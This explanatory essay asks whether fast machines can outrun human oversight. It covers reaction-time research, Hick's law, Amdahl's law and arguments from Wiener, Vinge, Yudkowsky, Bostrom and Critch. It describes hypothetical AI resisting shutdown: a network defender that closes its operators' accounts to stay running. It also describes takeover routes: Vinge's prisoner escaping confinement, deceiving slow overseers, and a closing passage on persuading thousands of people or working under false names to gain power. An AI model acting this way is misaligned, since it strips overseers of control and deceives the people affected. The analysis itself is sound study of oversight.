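# Machines that act faster than people can react: measuring the gap, recognising a fast mind, and keeping oversight

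## What reaction time and throughput measure

Some automatic systems detect a threat and respond to it before a person could intervene. Defence against distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks is a well-documented case. In a DDoS attack, many machines send traffic to one server or network at once, until it can no longer serve its ordinary users. Cloudflare, a company that carries web traffic for its customers and filters out attacks, runs software that recognises the attack traffic and blocks it without human approval. In its *DDoS Threat Report H1 2026*, Cloudflare (2026) describes record-breaking attacks that lasted only 35 seconds, and adds that the attack is already over by the time an alert reaches a security analyst. CyberInsider's *Cloudflare mitigates record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack in Q4 2025* describes one 35-second attack that peaked at 31.4 trillion bits per second.

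A defender like this raises three questions. The first is how fast it is compared with a person. The second is whether an observer who saw only its behaviour could tell that it is a machine, and whether its speed is any evidence of a mind. The third is who can check it if it has finished before anyone looks.

All of these depend on what "fast" means, and the Cloudflare case shows how easily the meaning shifts. The attack lasted thirty-five seconds and a human reaction takes about a quarter of a second, so an analyst watching the right graph could press a button with half a minute to spare. The full response takes too long because the alert has to reach someone, who has to read it, rule out an ordinary burst of visitors, choose a filter and switch it on. Cloudflare, which sells the automatic defence, says people are also too slow to respond to attacks that last ten minutes. That seems less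 convincing, since a team on watch with a rehearsed plan could probably do something useful in that time.

### The time budget

The time budget of an event is the time between its first detectable sign and the last moment at which a response still helps. A response is worth having only if

time to sense + time to decide + time to act ≤ time budget.

In an invented example, a radar first detects an object 600 metres from a ship, flying straight at it at 300 metres a second, so the object will arrive in 2 seconds. The radar needs 0.3 seconds to confirm the detection, a computer needs 0.1 seconds to choose a response, and a gun needs 1 second to aim, fire and hit. These steps take 1.4 seconds, leaving 0.6 seconds. If the gun has to wait for a person's permission, the person must notice the display, judge what it shows and press a button within that time.

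The margin disappears if the gun must hit the object at least 150 metres out to keep debris from striking the ship. The time available then falls to 450 / 300 = 1.5 seconds, and the person's share falls to 0.1 seconds, which is shorter than a human reaction. Each extra second for judgement requires another 300 metres of detection range, so ten extra seconds would require a radar with three kilometres more range.

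Speeding up the machine's own steps also helps the person. If the radar and computer together took 0.2 seconds instead of 0.4, the person would have 0.2 seconds more. So a fast machine doesn't by itself exclude the person, because its designers can use the time it saves either for human judgement or for a faster reaction. A system that acts unless a person stops it gives that person slightly more time, because they can also use the aiming time, up to the moment of firing.

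### Four things that "fast" can mean

People use the one word for at least four quantities:

- the delay before a response, which is reaction time in a person and response latency in a machine;
- throughput, which is how much gets done per unit of time, whatever the delay before each item is finished;
- the speed of step-by-step thought, which one can express as a speed multiple: how many times faster than a person a system does the same mental work;
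- the time to finish a whole task, including any waiting.

Adding workers raises throughput but does not shorten reaction time. Suppose checking one security alert takes a person ten minutes. The table compares that person with a hundred such people and with one worker who thinks ten times as fast.

| | One person | A hundred people | One worker at ten times the speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay before one alert has its answer | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
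| Throughput | 6 an hour | 600 an hour | 60 an hour |
| Speed multiple | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Time to finish 600 separate alerts | 100 hours | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Time to finish 600 ten-minute steps, each needing the result of the one before | 100 hours | 100 hours | 10 hours |

A hundred people easily beat the fast worker on throughput and on any job that divides into separate pieces, but they don't shorten the delay for a single alert or speed up a chain of steps in which each step can't start until the previous one finishes. So a claim that some system is "a hundred times faster than a human team" could be true for one row of the table and false for the others.

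Published throughput figures are easy to mistake for reaction times. In its *DDoS Threat Report 2026 Q3*, Cloudflare (2026) counts 18.2 million network-layer attacks that its systems blocked in three months, or an average of one every 0.44 seconds. That rate is a throughput, and a reaction time can't be worked out from it. It would be the same whether each attack took a millisecond or a minute to block, as long as the network could handle enough of them at once.

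Delay is also different from speed of thought. A mousetrap reacts very quickly without thinking, and a system that reasons much faster than a person may still answer late because the request waited in a queue. For the ship in the example, only the delay matters, but for a long piece of research, the speed of thought and the waiting between steps matter far more than the time to the first response.

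### How long a person takes to react

Psychologists have measured human delays since the nineteenth century. In a simple reaction-time test there is one kind of signal and one response, and the person gives it as soon as the signal appears. In a choice test there are several signals, each with its own response. The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders, who published his work in 1868, saw that the difference between such tests could be used to time a mental operation that nobody can observe directly. He also used a third test, with several signals of which the person must answer only one. Subtract the simple time from this third time, and what remains should be the time it takes to tell the signals apart; subtract the third time from the choice time, and what remains should be the time it takes to select a response. (The method assumes that adding a stage leaves the other stages unchanged,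 which later psychologists doubted.)

Woods, Wyma and colleagues measured simple reaction time in 1,469 adults aged 18 to 65 in Rotorua, New Zealand (*Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, 2015). A black-and-white bull's eye appeared on a screen for 200 milliseconds, to the left or right of a central cross, and each person clicked a mouse button as fast as possible whichever side it appeared on. Each person did 20 practice trials and then 120 test trials, with irregular gaps of 1 to 1.8 seconds so that nobody could click to a rhythm. Woods and colleagues discarded any response within 110 milliseconds of the signal as a false alarm.

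The average reaction time was 231 milliseconds, including delays from the equipment. Using a light sensor on the screen and an electronic relay on the dismantled mouse, the team found that the monitor added 11.0 milliseconds and the mouse 6.8. Without those delays, the average was 213. The team also used a subtraction much like Donders's. They estimated from a finger-tapping test how long each person needed to start a movement, then subtracted that time, which left about 131 milliseconds for detecting the signal. Reactions slowed by about half a millisecond per year of age, but detection did not, so the slowing seems to come from the movement.

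Scalp recordings give a rough check on that split. In *Stimulus-dependent deliberation process leading to a specific motor action*, the brain's first large response to a visual signal came at roughly 100 to 115 milliseconds, both in a plain motor task and in one that required deliberation. In the motor task with a right-pointing arrow, the key press came at about 265 milliseconds, so a good part of the human delay passes before there is anything to decide about.

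The figure of 231 milliseconds is slightly below the range of averages in the earlier studies that Woods and colleagues compare, which run from 233 to nearly 400. They put part of the spread down to computers that add delays of up to 100 milliseconds. Francis Galton measured averages of 181 to 189 milliseconds in the 1880s and 1890s, and Woods and colleagues argue that people today are just as fast once one corrects for equipment. Woodley of Menie, te Nijenhuis and Murphy (2015) reanalysed large British samples in *The Victorians were still faster than us* and disagree. This dispute hardly matters for the time budget, because it is over some tens of milliseconds. It matters more that these times are close to best cases. The participants sat in a quiet room with a finger on the button, knew exactly what was coming and that it would come within two seconds, and had nothing to judge. Even so,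 they missed about 3% of the signals.

### What each extra choice costs

A supervisor usually has something to choose. The British psychologist William Edmund Hick measured what choosing costs in experiments that he published in 1952. He arranged ten lamps in a circle around a person whose fingers each rested on a separate key. Every five seconds a punched tape lit one lamp at random, the person pressed the matching key, and pens on a moving strip of paper recorded both events. Hick varied the number of lamps in use. Reaction time rose with that number, but by less and less for each lamp he added:

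T = b · log₂(n + 1)

Here T is the average reaction time, n is the number of equally likely signals, and b is a constant fitted to the data. The "+ 1" accounts for the possibility that no signal comes, since the person must also decide whether to respond at all. The logarithm is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so two bits identify one of four equally likely possibilities and three bits identify one of eight.

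Hick found that people gained information at about five bits a second, which makes b about 0.2 seconds per bit. With one possible signal, the formula gives 0.2 × log₂ 2 = 0.2 seconds. With three it gives 0.4, with seven 0.6, and with all ten about 0.7. In the ship example, the person had 0.6 seconds. Responding to a panel with seven equally likely alarms would take all of that time, even if the alarms needed no more interpretation than Hick's lamps and keys.

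Ray Hyman, an American psychologist, extended the result the next year to signals that are not equally likely. His version, the general form of the Hick–Hyman law, is

T = a + b · H, with H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of signal i, a is a fixed time for sensing and moving, and H is the entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely signals have an entropy of 1 bit. If one of them means "harmless" and comes 95% of the time, entropy falls to about 0.29 bits and the average response gets faster. This is less comforting than it sounds. Nearly all the responses in that average are to harmless signals, and people generally respond more slowly to a rare signal than to a common one. A watch officer with an excellent average may be slow on the one alarm that counts.

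Hick also asked people to go faster than they comfortably could and to accept mistakes. They responded faster but made more errors, so the rate at which they gained information stayed about the same. Practice flattens the law's slope, and so does a natural match between signal and response, as when a light on the left calls for the left hand. Eye movements barely follow the law. Later experiments with spoken answers suggest that most of the added time comes from uncertainty about which response to give, and less from uncertainty about which signal came. If that holds for control rooms, a single stop button would help more than a cleaner display with six options.

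### Ten bits a second

Hick calculated his throughput of five bits a second from reaction times. Others soon calculated throughput for movement too. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts that Paul Fitts expressed the difficulty of hitting a target in bits, divided it by the time people took to reach the target, and also found a roughly constant rate. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) gathered decades of such measurements, added several of their own from sport and games without running new experiments, and concluded that human behaviour as a whole runs at about 10 bits a second. According to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Zheng did not believe the number at first and checked it against the literature.

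Their measure is

I = H(A) − H(A | C)

The first term is the uncertainty about what a person will do in the next second. The second is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. Both terms count only differences that matter to the task. In typing, pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key a millisecond later does not. If the person makes no mistakes, the second term is zero and throughput equals the first.

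A very good typist copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, which is 2 words a second, at 5 characters a word. Each character of English carries only about 1 bit, far less than the number of keys would suggest, because the letters before it make it easy to guess. The typist's rate is therefore 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second. This result depends heavily on the assumption about predictability, which Zheng and Meister support with the fact that expert typists slow down sharply on random letters. Most people type much more slowly than the expert; the New York Times (2024) reports a Finnish analysis of 168,000 volunteers who averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits a second by the same arithmetic.

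To test whether fingers are the bottleneck, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded, because they inspect the cube before they move it. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so taking one in means acquiring about 65 bits. A record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second, with hardly any movement. Memorising a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds works out to about 18 bits a second, and memorising binary digits for five minutes to about 5.

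The senses take in far more information than behaviour uses. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye at 1.6 billion bits a second, about a hundred million times as much. They trace much of the gap to the fact that the eye and the early visual brain process thousands of patches of the image in parallel, while deliberate thought handles one thing at a time. When two tasks arrive close together, a person responds to the second only after the first. One person therefore can't do what the hundred people in the table did, and a supervisor who gets two alarms at once has to deal with them one after the other.

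There are good reasons not to lean hard on the number 10. Zheng and Meister's own list of activities runs from about 5 to 50 bits a second, with reading at 28 to 45 and brief object recognition at 30 to 50. They call many of the figures rough, reliable within a factor of two. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, summarises the same evidence as "less than 50 bits per second", which is probably the safer way to put it. (He writes for Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants and so has a stake in how much information a brain can send.)

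A more basic objection is that the measure leaves out unconscious control of movement. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that counting the signals by which people stand, walk and recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate, though he accepted the estimate for conscious tasks. Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that turning one face of a cube counts as a single choice, and that the grip, joint movements and corrections by touch that carry it out do not count. Jiang also points out that every estimate comes from behaviour produced through an ordinary body, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings remains possible. Nobody has measured such a stream. The estimate is best read as a rate for deliberate, task-relevant choices, which are the kind that oversight requires.

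The figure of 10 bits a second is still a throughput, and it is easy to misuse as a delay. A veto is one bit, so at that rate it should take a tenth of a second, yet people need more than twice that to click a mouse in response to a bull's eye they are waiting for. Most of the time before a veto goes to taking in the information a person needs to decide. At Zheng and Meister's reading rates of 28 to 45 characters a second, an alert of 1,000 characters takes between 22 and 36 seconds to read once. At the slower rate, the 35-second attack would be over before the analyst reached the last line. On the ship, a person could read three to five words in 0.6 seconds.

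## The view that speed alone could put a machine beyond human control

Several writers have argued that people may react too slowly to keep control of a fast machine. In the older version of the argument, a machine does something harmful and irreversible before anyone can stop it. Later writers added that a machine that reasons faster than its overseers could do months' worth of planning in hours.

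### Wiener's warning about delay

The older version comes from Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) responded to the common reassurance at the time that nothing comes out of a machine that people did not put in, so they can always step in and change what it does. He accepted that people might in principle come to understand any machine they build, but worried that they might do so only long after it had finished its task, when criticism would be useless. He compared this to a car that may hit a wall before its driver can see the danger and stop.

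Wiener's example of a machine surpassing its maker was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy by studying the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. The program was harmless, but nobody could follow all the steps by which it arrived at its moves, and he expected the same to be true of machines with more serious jobs.

To stop a machine in time, a person needs a working off switch and the information that shows when to use it. Wiener compared the second need to ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles can't stand up because he no longer senses his body's position. In the time budget, this is the time to sense. Wiener also describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Although nothing in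 the factory happens in milliseconds, the bottles pile up faster than news of them reaches the owner. Wiener says this kind of trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different timescales, whichever is faster.

Wiener concluded that if people use a machine whose action is too fast and irrevocable for them to interrupt, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) describes speed as his most basic reason for doubting that people can master their machines. That seems fair, but in this essay the wrong purpose matters as much as the speed, because a fast machine with the right purpose would just finish its task sooner.

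### Vinge's prisoner and Yudkowsky's aliens

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, makes the argument from thinking time in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He calls confining a superhuman machine "intrinsically impractical", disagreeing with the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine one, examine its results and use them safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked at home, with only limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argues that the prisoner would surely find a way out over some years of the prisoner's own time.

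At that multiple, one year for the prisoner is 32 seconds for the masters, and a ten-minute coffee break gives the prisoner 19 years. Vinge called this fast but otherwise human-level thinking "weak superhumanity". He believed that the best guesses about the future would come from thinking about minds that are better as well as faster, since a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years might never produce a human insight. But he argued that even weak superhumanity would be enough to escape confinement.

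If a master takes ten seconds to answer a question, the prisoner experiences a 116-day wait. A very fast mind in a slow world receives little information for the time it has to think, and it might spend most of that time idle.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, replies with a story, *That Alien Message* (2008), set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and people like Einstein are one in a thousand. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern, one bit a second, for about a month and a half. The next pattern arrives ten years later. The patterns turn out to be successive images of another universe, whose slow inhabitants are running the Earth as a simulation. Between patterns, scientists work out most of that universe's physics from a handful of images. A million years later, the aliens let the humans reply. The humans pretend to be stupid, talk the aliens into giving them internet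 access, break into the aliens' computers, and trick one of them into mixing some vials that arrive by post. The vials contain the parts of tiny machines, which then act for the humans at a more useful speed.

All this, from the first attempts at conversation to the end, takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years on Earth. Time on Earth therefore runs about sixty billion times faster, so a ten-year wait between images lasts about five milliseconds for the aliens. Yudkowsky argues that a mind can draw far more from a little data than people assume if it has long enough to think between observations.

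The story is a weak case for speed alone, though, because its humans are also smarter than the aliens, according to its last line, and there is a whole civilisation of them. It doesn't show what one ordinary mind could do with the same speed advantage. The humans' plan also still depends on an alien to mix the vials.

### Bostrom's definition and Critch's video

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its current name, speed superintelligence. *Speed superintelligence*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, paraphrases his definition as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. According to the reading-group notes in *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom distinguishes this from collective superintelligence, in which many smaller minds work together, and from quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that people can't manage in practice at any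 speed.

His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, meaning a computer model of a brain that is detailed enough to think as the brain does. In a passage from his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, an emulation at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom also imagines the faster-than-human mind watching a friend drop a teacup, which at 10,000 times sinks towards the carpet over several hours. (A cup falling from a metre up takes about 0.45 seconds, so it would really be an hour and a quarter. There would still be time to order another cup.)

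The emulation is a useful example because it is the same mind doing the same thinking in less time, so its speed multiple has a clear meaning. An AI system with a different design might be a thousand times faster than a person at translating a page but slower at noticing that a plan is silly, so no single number would describe its speed.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, uses the speed difference to explain AI risk to newcomers. He found that when he told people one story of how AI could go wrong, they thought of a way to prevent that outcome and stopped worrying. So he began instead with a video of people on a station platform in extreme slow motion, where almost nobody seems to move. He asks his listeners to imagine digital minds for which humans are about as active as plants or rocks, and then a year of such minds making decisions all over the world. The picture applies whether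 one AI system is in charge or there is a whole economy of them.

Critch reports trying the argument on around 30 people, about half of whom saw the video. Those who saw it seemed to spend longer coming up with their own ideas of what could go wrong. This is an informal impression of how persuasive the video is, and it doesn't show whether the argument is right. Critch put the video's slowdown at around 100 times, but one reader calculated from the frame rates (1,300 a second in filming, 50 in playback) that it was probably 26. If so, people look like statues at about a quarter of the slowdown Critch cited. He grants that speed is neither necessary for a catastrophe nor enough to cause one.

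### The argument as premises

Put together, the case runs roughly as follows.

1. A machine can do the mental work of planning and acting *k* times as fast as a person.
2. People control a running machine through a loop. They notice what it is doing, work out whether something is wrong, decide what to do about it, and intervene. This takes them a time *t*.
3. Meanwhile the machine has *k* × *t* of working time, measured in what a person would need for the same work.
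4. If *k* is large enough, the machine can use that time to finish something irreversible, or to make the intervention fail.
5. The machine is doing something that its overseers would want to stop.
6. Therefore its overseers can't count on stopping it.

Wiener's version requires only weak forms of these premises. His machine needs only to be fast at its own task, finish before anyone intervenes, and have a slightly wrong purpose. Vinge and Yudkowsky assume much more, that the machine is a general planner working against the people in charge of it.

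One objection to premise 4 is that a fast thinker still has to wait for slow things, such as deliveries and laboratory results. Premise 2 leaves out whatever people do before they switch the machine on. Premise 5 has nothing to do with speed, and it is easy to miss because it is an unstated assumption in the thought experiments. Vinge's prisoner, for example, is a human being, who would naturally want to get out.

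### What a speed multiple buys

The table shows the results of the arithmetic in premise 3. Each entry is the thinking time a machine gets while people do the activity listed on the left.

| What people do | At 10 times | At 100 times | At 10,000 times | At 10 million times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| React to a light (0.25 seconds) | 2.5 seconds | 25 seconds | 42 minutes | 29 days |
| Hold a one-hour meeting | 10 hours | 4 days | 1.1 years | 1,100 years |
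| Deliberate for a day | 10 days | 100 days | 27 years | 27,000 years |

While people deliberate for a day, a machine running at 100 times human speed has the equivalent of 100 days to think. Because it doesn't sleep, it can use all 2,400 hours, which equal 300 eight-hour working days, more than most people work in a year. This assumes that the machine has something useful to think about and never waits for a result.

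The speed multiple also affects which kinds of oversight could still work. Suppose that Vinge's prisoner needs three years of thinking to escape. At a million times human speed, that takes 95 seconds, and the masters have little chance of noticing anything. At 100 times, it takes 11 days. A guard with a finger on a button would probably still be too slow to react to any single move, but a weekly inspection would happen before the escape.

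### Why ten million is the wrong number

Critch's own figure was much higher than 100. He wrote that transistors can fire about 10 million times faster than brain cells, so digital minds might eventually run 10 million times faster than people. When a reader asked where this came from, another supplied the likely division. A processor's clock ticks about a billion times a second (1 GHz), a neuron can fire about a hundred times a second (100 Hz), and

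10⁹ / 10² = 10⁷.

*Superintelligence 5* also gives the figure in its summary of Bostrom's book, but there the claim is that digital minds could have components ten million times faster than neurons. It doesn't follow that the minds would be faster by the same factor.

A clock tick and a neuron's firing are different amounts of work. In one tick, a circuit might add two numbers. A neuron that fires has combined signals from many other neurons, and billions of neurons work at the same time. What matters for speed of thought is how many steps, one after another, each system needs for the same piece of thinking:

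*k* = 10⁷ × (steps in the brain) / (steps in the machine)

Here a step in the brain is a hundredth of a second, and a step in the machine is one tick. The machine is 10 million times as fast only if it needs the same number of steps as the brain to do the same task, and there is no reason to expect that. The volunteers in Rotorua took 231 milliseconds, or about 23 brain steps, to see a bull's eye and click a mouse. A machine 10 million times as fast would have to do this in 23 ticks, or 23 billionths of a second. A simple circuit could respond to a flash that quickly, but 23 ticks is very little time to run any large model of a mind.

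The 100 Hz figure is also questionable. One of Critch's readers put the fastest neurons at around 1,000 Hz and the median at around 1 Hz. Dividing by the fastest rate gives a multiple of one million, while dividing by the median gives one billion. The machine's estimated speed advantage therefore varies by a factor of a thousand depending on which neuron is used.

More hardware can reduce the number of steps done in sequence by doing more of them at once. A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimated that purpose-built chips could run an AI model one to two million times faster than a brain, assuming neurons run at 1 to 2 kHz. The commenter thought this would take about 2,400 times as much hardware as one running copy of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which was rumoured to use 128 high-end chips. The hardware estimate rests on a rumour and shouldn't carry much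 weight, but it suggests a problem for stories of escape, because a model that owed its speed to rare hardware would lose that speed if it copied itself onto ordinary computers.

Several of Critch's readers rejected the figure of 10 million but kept the argument. One thought a speed advantage of 100 times was entirely plausible, particularly for a system that could use 100 times the energy, and that most of the argument still worked at that speed. A commenter in the forum thread *Good depictions of speed mismatches between advanced AI* reasoned that if chips are 10 million times faster than neurons, and people are 100,000 times worse than the brain at making the parts work in parallel, the machine is still 100 times faster. That is the formula above with 100,000 machine steps for each step of the brain. The argument can therefore tolerate a lot of inefficiency, but the 100,000 is a guess,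 and a high enough figure would remove the advantage.

Another reader defended the figure of 100 times with a comparison to war or business. If one side had only four days in each year and the other had all of them, the slow side would be in serious trouble even if it had a perfectly secure room to plan in.

Recent forecasts are in this lower range. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes an AI workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times their speed. A later system in the scenario thinks at about 50 times human speed, so it does about a year's thinking every week. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, wrote of roughly 10 to 100 times human speed in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. These are expectations about future systems, not measurements of existing ones. Even at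 the bottom of Amodei's range, a system could do 80 hours of human work, or two ordinary working weeks, while its overseer slept for eight hours.

### A defender that blocks its own operators

The automatic defender against network attacks already acts far too fast for a person to approve each action. Suppose its makers turn it into an agent that can close accounts and shut down programs anywhere on the network, as well as filter traffic. One night it begins to block a hospital's legitimate connections, and its operators decide to stop it.

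The operators' attempt to shut down the defender resembles an intrusion. Someone logs in at an unusual hour with high privileges and immediately tries to switch off the security software, much as a competent intruder would. If the defender classes the login as an attack, it can close the account before the command takes effect. In an invented example, the stop command needs two seconds to pass its checks and shut the program down, but the defender needs only a twentieth of a second to recognise the login and close the account. The operators try a second account and lose that one too. Each attempt takes them minutes, and the defender blocks it with almost no effort, so someone soon has to drive to the building and pull out a cable.

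Speed decides who wins this race, but it doesn't explain why the defender would resist being stopped. A defender that always accepted a genuine stop command would leave the account open and be off two seconds later, however fast it was. The case therefore works only if the defender counts its own continued operation, or the rules it currently follows, as part of what it must protect, and doesn't rank the operators' right to change these things above protecting them.

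This could be true because of an ordinary design mistake. The makers tell the software to block anything that would disable the network's protection, and forget to exempt themselves. The software has no drive to preserve itself and may be unable to identify its operators. This is Wiener's case, in which the purpose built into the machine doesn't quite match the one its makers intended. A more worrying defender would recognise the command as genuine and block it anyway, because it had worked out that it can't protect the network once it is off. To do that, it would have to plan ahead and give its task priority over the people who set it. Neither kind of defender has to think many times faster than people to act before they can, since a short response latency is enough.

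If the makers fixed this by having the defender obey any command that carries the operators' credentials, an intruder who stole the right credentials could turn off the whole defence with a single message. The makers would therefore have a reason to let the defender question its orders, but any discretion they gave it for that purpose could also work against them. Wiener described this kind of conflict in general terms when he wrote that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. Vinge thought competition would favour unrestricted machines, because rules strict enough to keep a machine safe would also make it less able than rivals without them. That probably overstates the problem for the defender, because its makers could put the off switch on separate equipment that it cannot affect and still let it question every order that arrives over the network.

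## The view that the physical world and slow steps limit what speed gains

Someone can accept that machines could think a thousand or more times faster than people and still doubt the argument from speed, because thinking is only part of most tasks. The rest is waiting for laboratory cultures to grow, parts to arrive and people to reply, which faster thought doesn't shorten.

### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic comes from computer design. In 1967 the American computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can use them, while the rest takes as long as before. If a share *p* of the original time becomes *s* times faster, the whole task becomes faster by a factor of

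S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The bottom of the fraction is the new duration as a share of the old one: the unchanged part plus the shrunken part.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 90 go on thinking and 10 on waiting for deliveries, tests and signatures. A machine takes over the thinking and does it 1,000 times faster. The 90 days shrink to 0.09 days, or a little over two hours, but the 10 days of waiting remain. The project now takes 10.09 days, and

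S = 1 / (0.1 + 0.0009) ≈ 9.9.

The whole task is only about 10 times faster, and infinitely fast thinking would save only two more hours. The table gives the overall gain for other cases.

| Share of the task that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times | 1,000 times | 10 million times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
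| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

In the 90% row, making thinking 100 times faster already gives most of the possible gain. Whether Critch's figure of 10 million is right therefore hardly matters in that row, though it still matters a good deal in the bottom row.

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the law to AI in chip design. If writing a candidate design takes a fifth of the total time, a tool that writes it 20 times faster makes the whole job only 1.235 times faster, and no tool could make it more than 1.25 times faster. The paper cautions that AI agents may also speed up specification, debugging and checking, which would make *p* larger. It also notes that some steps run side by side, so the total time depends on the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another.

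A fast machine could also think while it waits. At 1,000 times human speed, the project's 10 days of waiting give it about 27 years of thinking time. It could prepare a response to every possible test result and act as soon as the result came in. But this preparation saves only the two hours of thinking that were left. To gain much more, the machine has to shorten or avoid the waiting.

### Experiments and manufacture

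Amodei expects very powerful AI soon, but he takes these limits seriously. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he qualifies his estimate of AI's speed by noting that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may hold it back. In his earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he wrote that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and used an idea from economics to explain why. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and he argued that we should ask in the same way what runs short when intelligence is plentiful. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) reprints the air force passage.

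In biology, the slow step is often the experiment. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes Amodei's point that many procedures involve growing bacteria or other cells, which can't be rushed. The delays add up when each experiment depends on the one before. Ten rounds of two weeks each take 20 weeks, even if the planning between rounds takes no time.

New drugs then need regulatory approval. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei puts the typical time at seven to eight years in both the United States and Europe, and warns that faster discovery could overload the system. Delays would then be worse than Amdahl's law suggests, because the law assumes that the slow part always takes the same time. If an agency can review 50 drugs a year and 500 are submitted, the backlog grows by 450 every year.

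One reply is that a better thinker would need fewer experiments. In the forum thread *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, which returns to this argument repeatedly, a commenter quotes Amodei telling the columnist Ross Douthat that "at some level, you just have to try things". Another answers that the known laws of physics fit on a postcard, so in principle most experiments only save computation. This goes too far because, as a third commenter points out, the laws describe how things change but not what exists to begin with, so nobody could deduce from them that there are dogs. It is harder to dismiss the more modest claim that the number of experiments people need is a poor guide to the number a much better thinker would need. If each round of experiments takes two weeks, cutting ten rounds to two would shorten the work from 20 weeks to four. Amodei expects simulation to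 replace some slow steps, such as testing a drug's toxicity in several animal species, and he rejects the view that greater intelligence would add very little. How far such savings could go is an open question, and the answer probably varies by field.

Manufacturing has the same problem, and so does any attempt to speed it up. A machine that needs faster robots or more computer chips has to rely on existing factories and power stations to produce them. It could design better factories, but existing factories would have to make the parts.

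Amodei responds to the related objection that an AI system has no body by arguing that it could take over machines people have already built, such as self-driving cars, and could speed up research on new ones. He adds that people already do many things on behalf of someone they have never met. Using existing machines avoids the wait for new equipment, but the AI system would still be limited by how fast those machines can move.

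### Motion and signal delay

Several of Critch's readers objected that he had assumed too readily that fast thinking leads to fast action. One gave the example of a military drone that needs a human operator's confirmation before it fires. The operator is the slowest part. If an AI system replaces the operator, the drone itself becomes the slowest part, and making it move 100 times faster would take at least 10,000 times the energy.

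The reason is that the energy of a moving object grows with the square of its speed:

E = ½ · m · v²

A 2-kilogram drone flying at 15 metres a second has 225 joules of kinetic energy. At 1,500 metres a second, more than four times the speed of sound, it would have 2.25 million joules, roughly what ten laptop batteries hold. To make the same short movement in a hundredth of the time, its motors would have to supply 10,000 times the energy in a hundredth of the time, which is a million times the power and more than any existing drone could produce or survive.

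The objection is right about the physics, but the danger doesn't depend on drones flying 100 times faster. A drone that no longer waits for confirmation fires sooner, even at its ordinary flying speed. The reader who made the objection conceded a similar point, that an AI system might use ordinary drones far more effectively by choosing the attacks that most damaged an opponent's morale and coordination.

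Distance also causes delay, because light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. A message from London to New York and back, about 11,000 kilometres, takes at least 55 milliseconds. That is equivalent to only 5.5 seconds for a mind running at 100 times human speed, but more than six days for one running at 10 million times human speed. Signal delay therefore offers little reassurance about the speeds that recent forecasts mention, although it makes the most extreme speeds less useful for any system spread over several places.

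### Waiting for people

A machine trying to gain power would need people to do things for it, at least at first, and people work at their own speed. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models this limit with Amdahl's formula, treating AI agents as the processors and human thought about the unfamiliar parts of a job as the share that cannot be sped up. If that share is 5%, even an unlimited number of agents makes the job at most 20 times faster. The paper's simulations only work out what the model's assumptions imply.

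The paper also mentions a counterpoint by John Gustafson, an American computer scientist, who observed in 1988 that people with bigger computers usually take on bigger problems. Amdahl's law is about finishing a fixed task sooner. A system that can't finish one project any sooner may still be able to run a thousand at once.

One of Critch's readers applied this to people. A fast system could talk to thousands of them at once, give each its full attention, and hang up on anyone who wasn't persuaded. At 100 times human speed, a ten-second pause gives it 17 minutes to consider its next sentence and look things up. Another reader suggested that it could earn money by doing a thousand remote jobs under different names, then set up companies and hire employees for tasks that required a human body.

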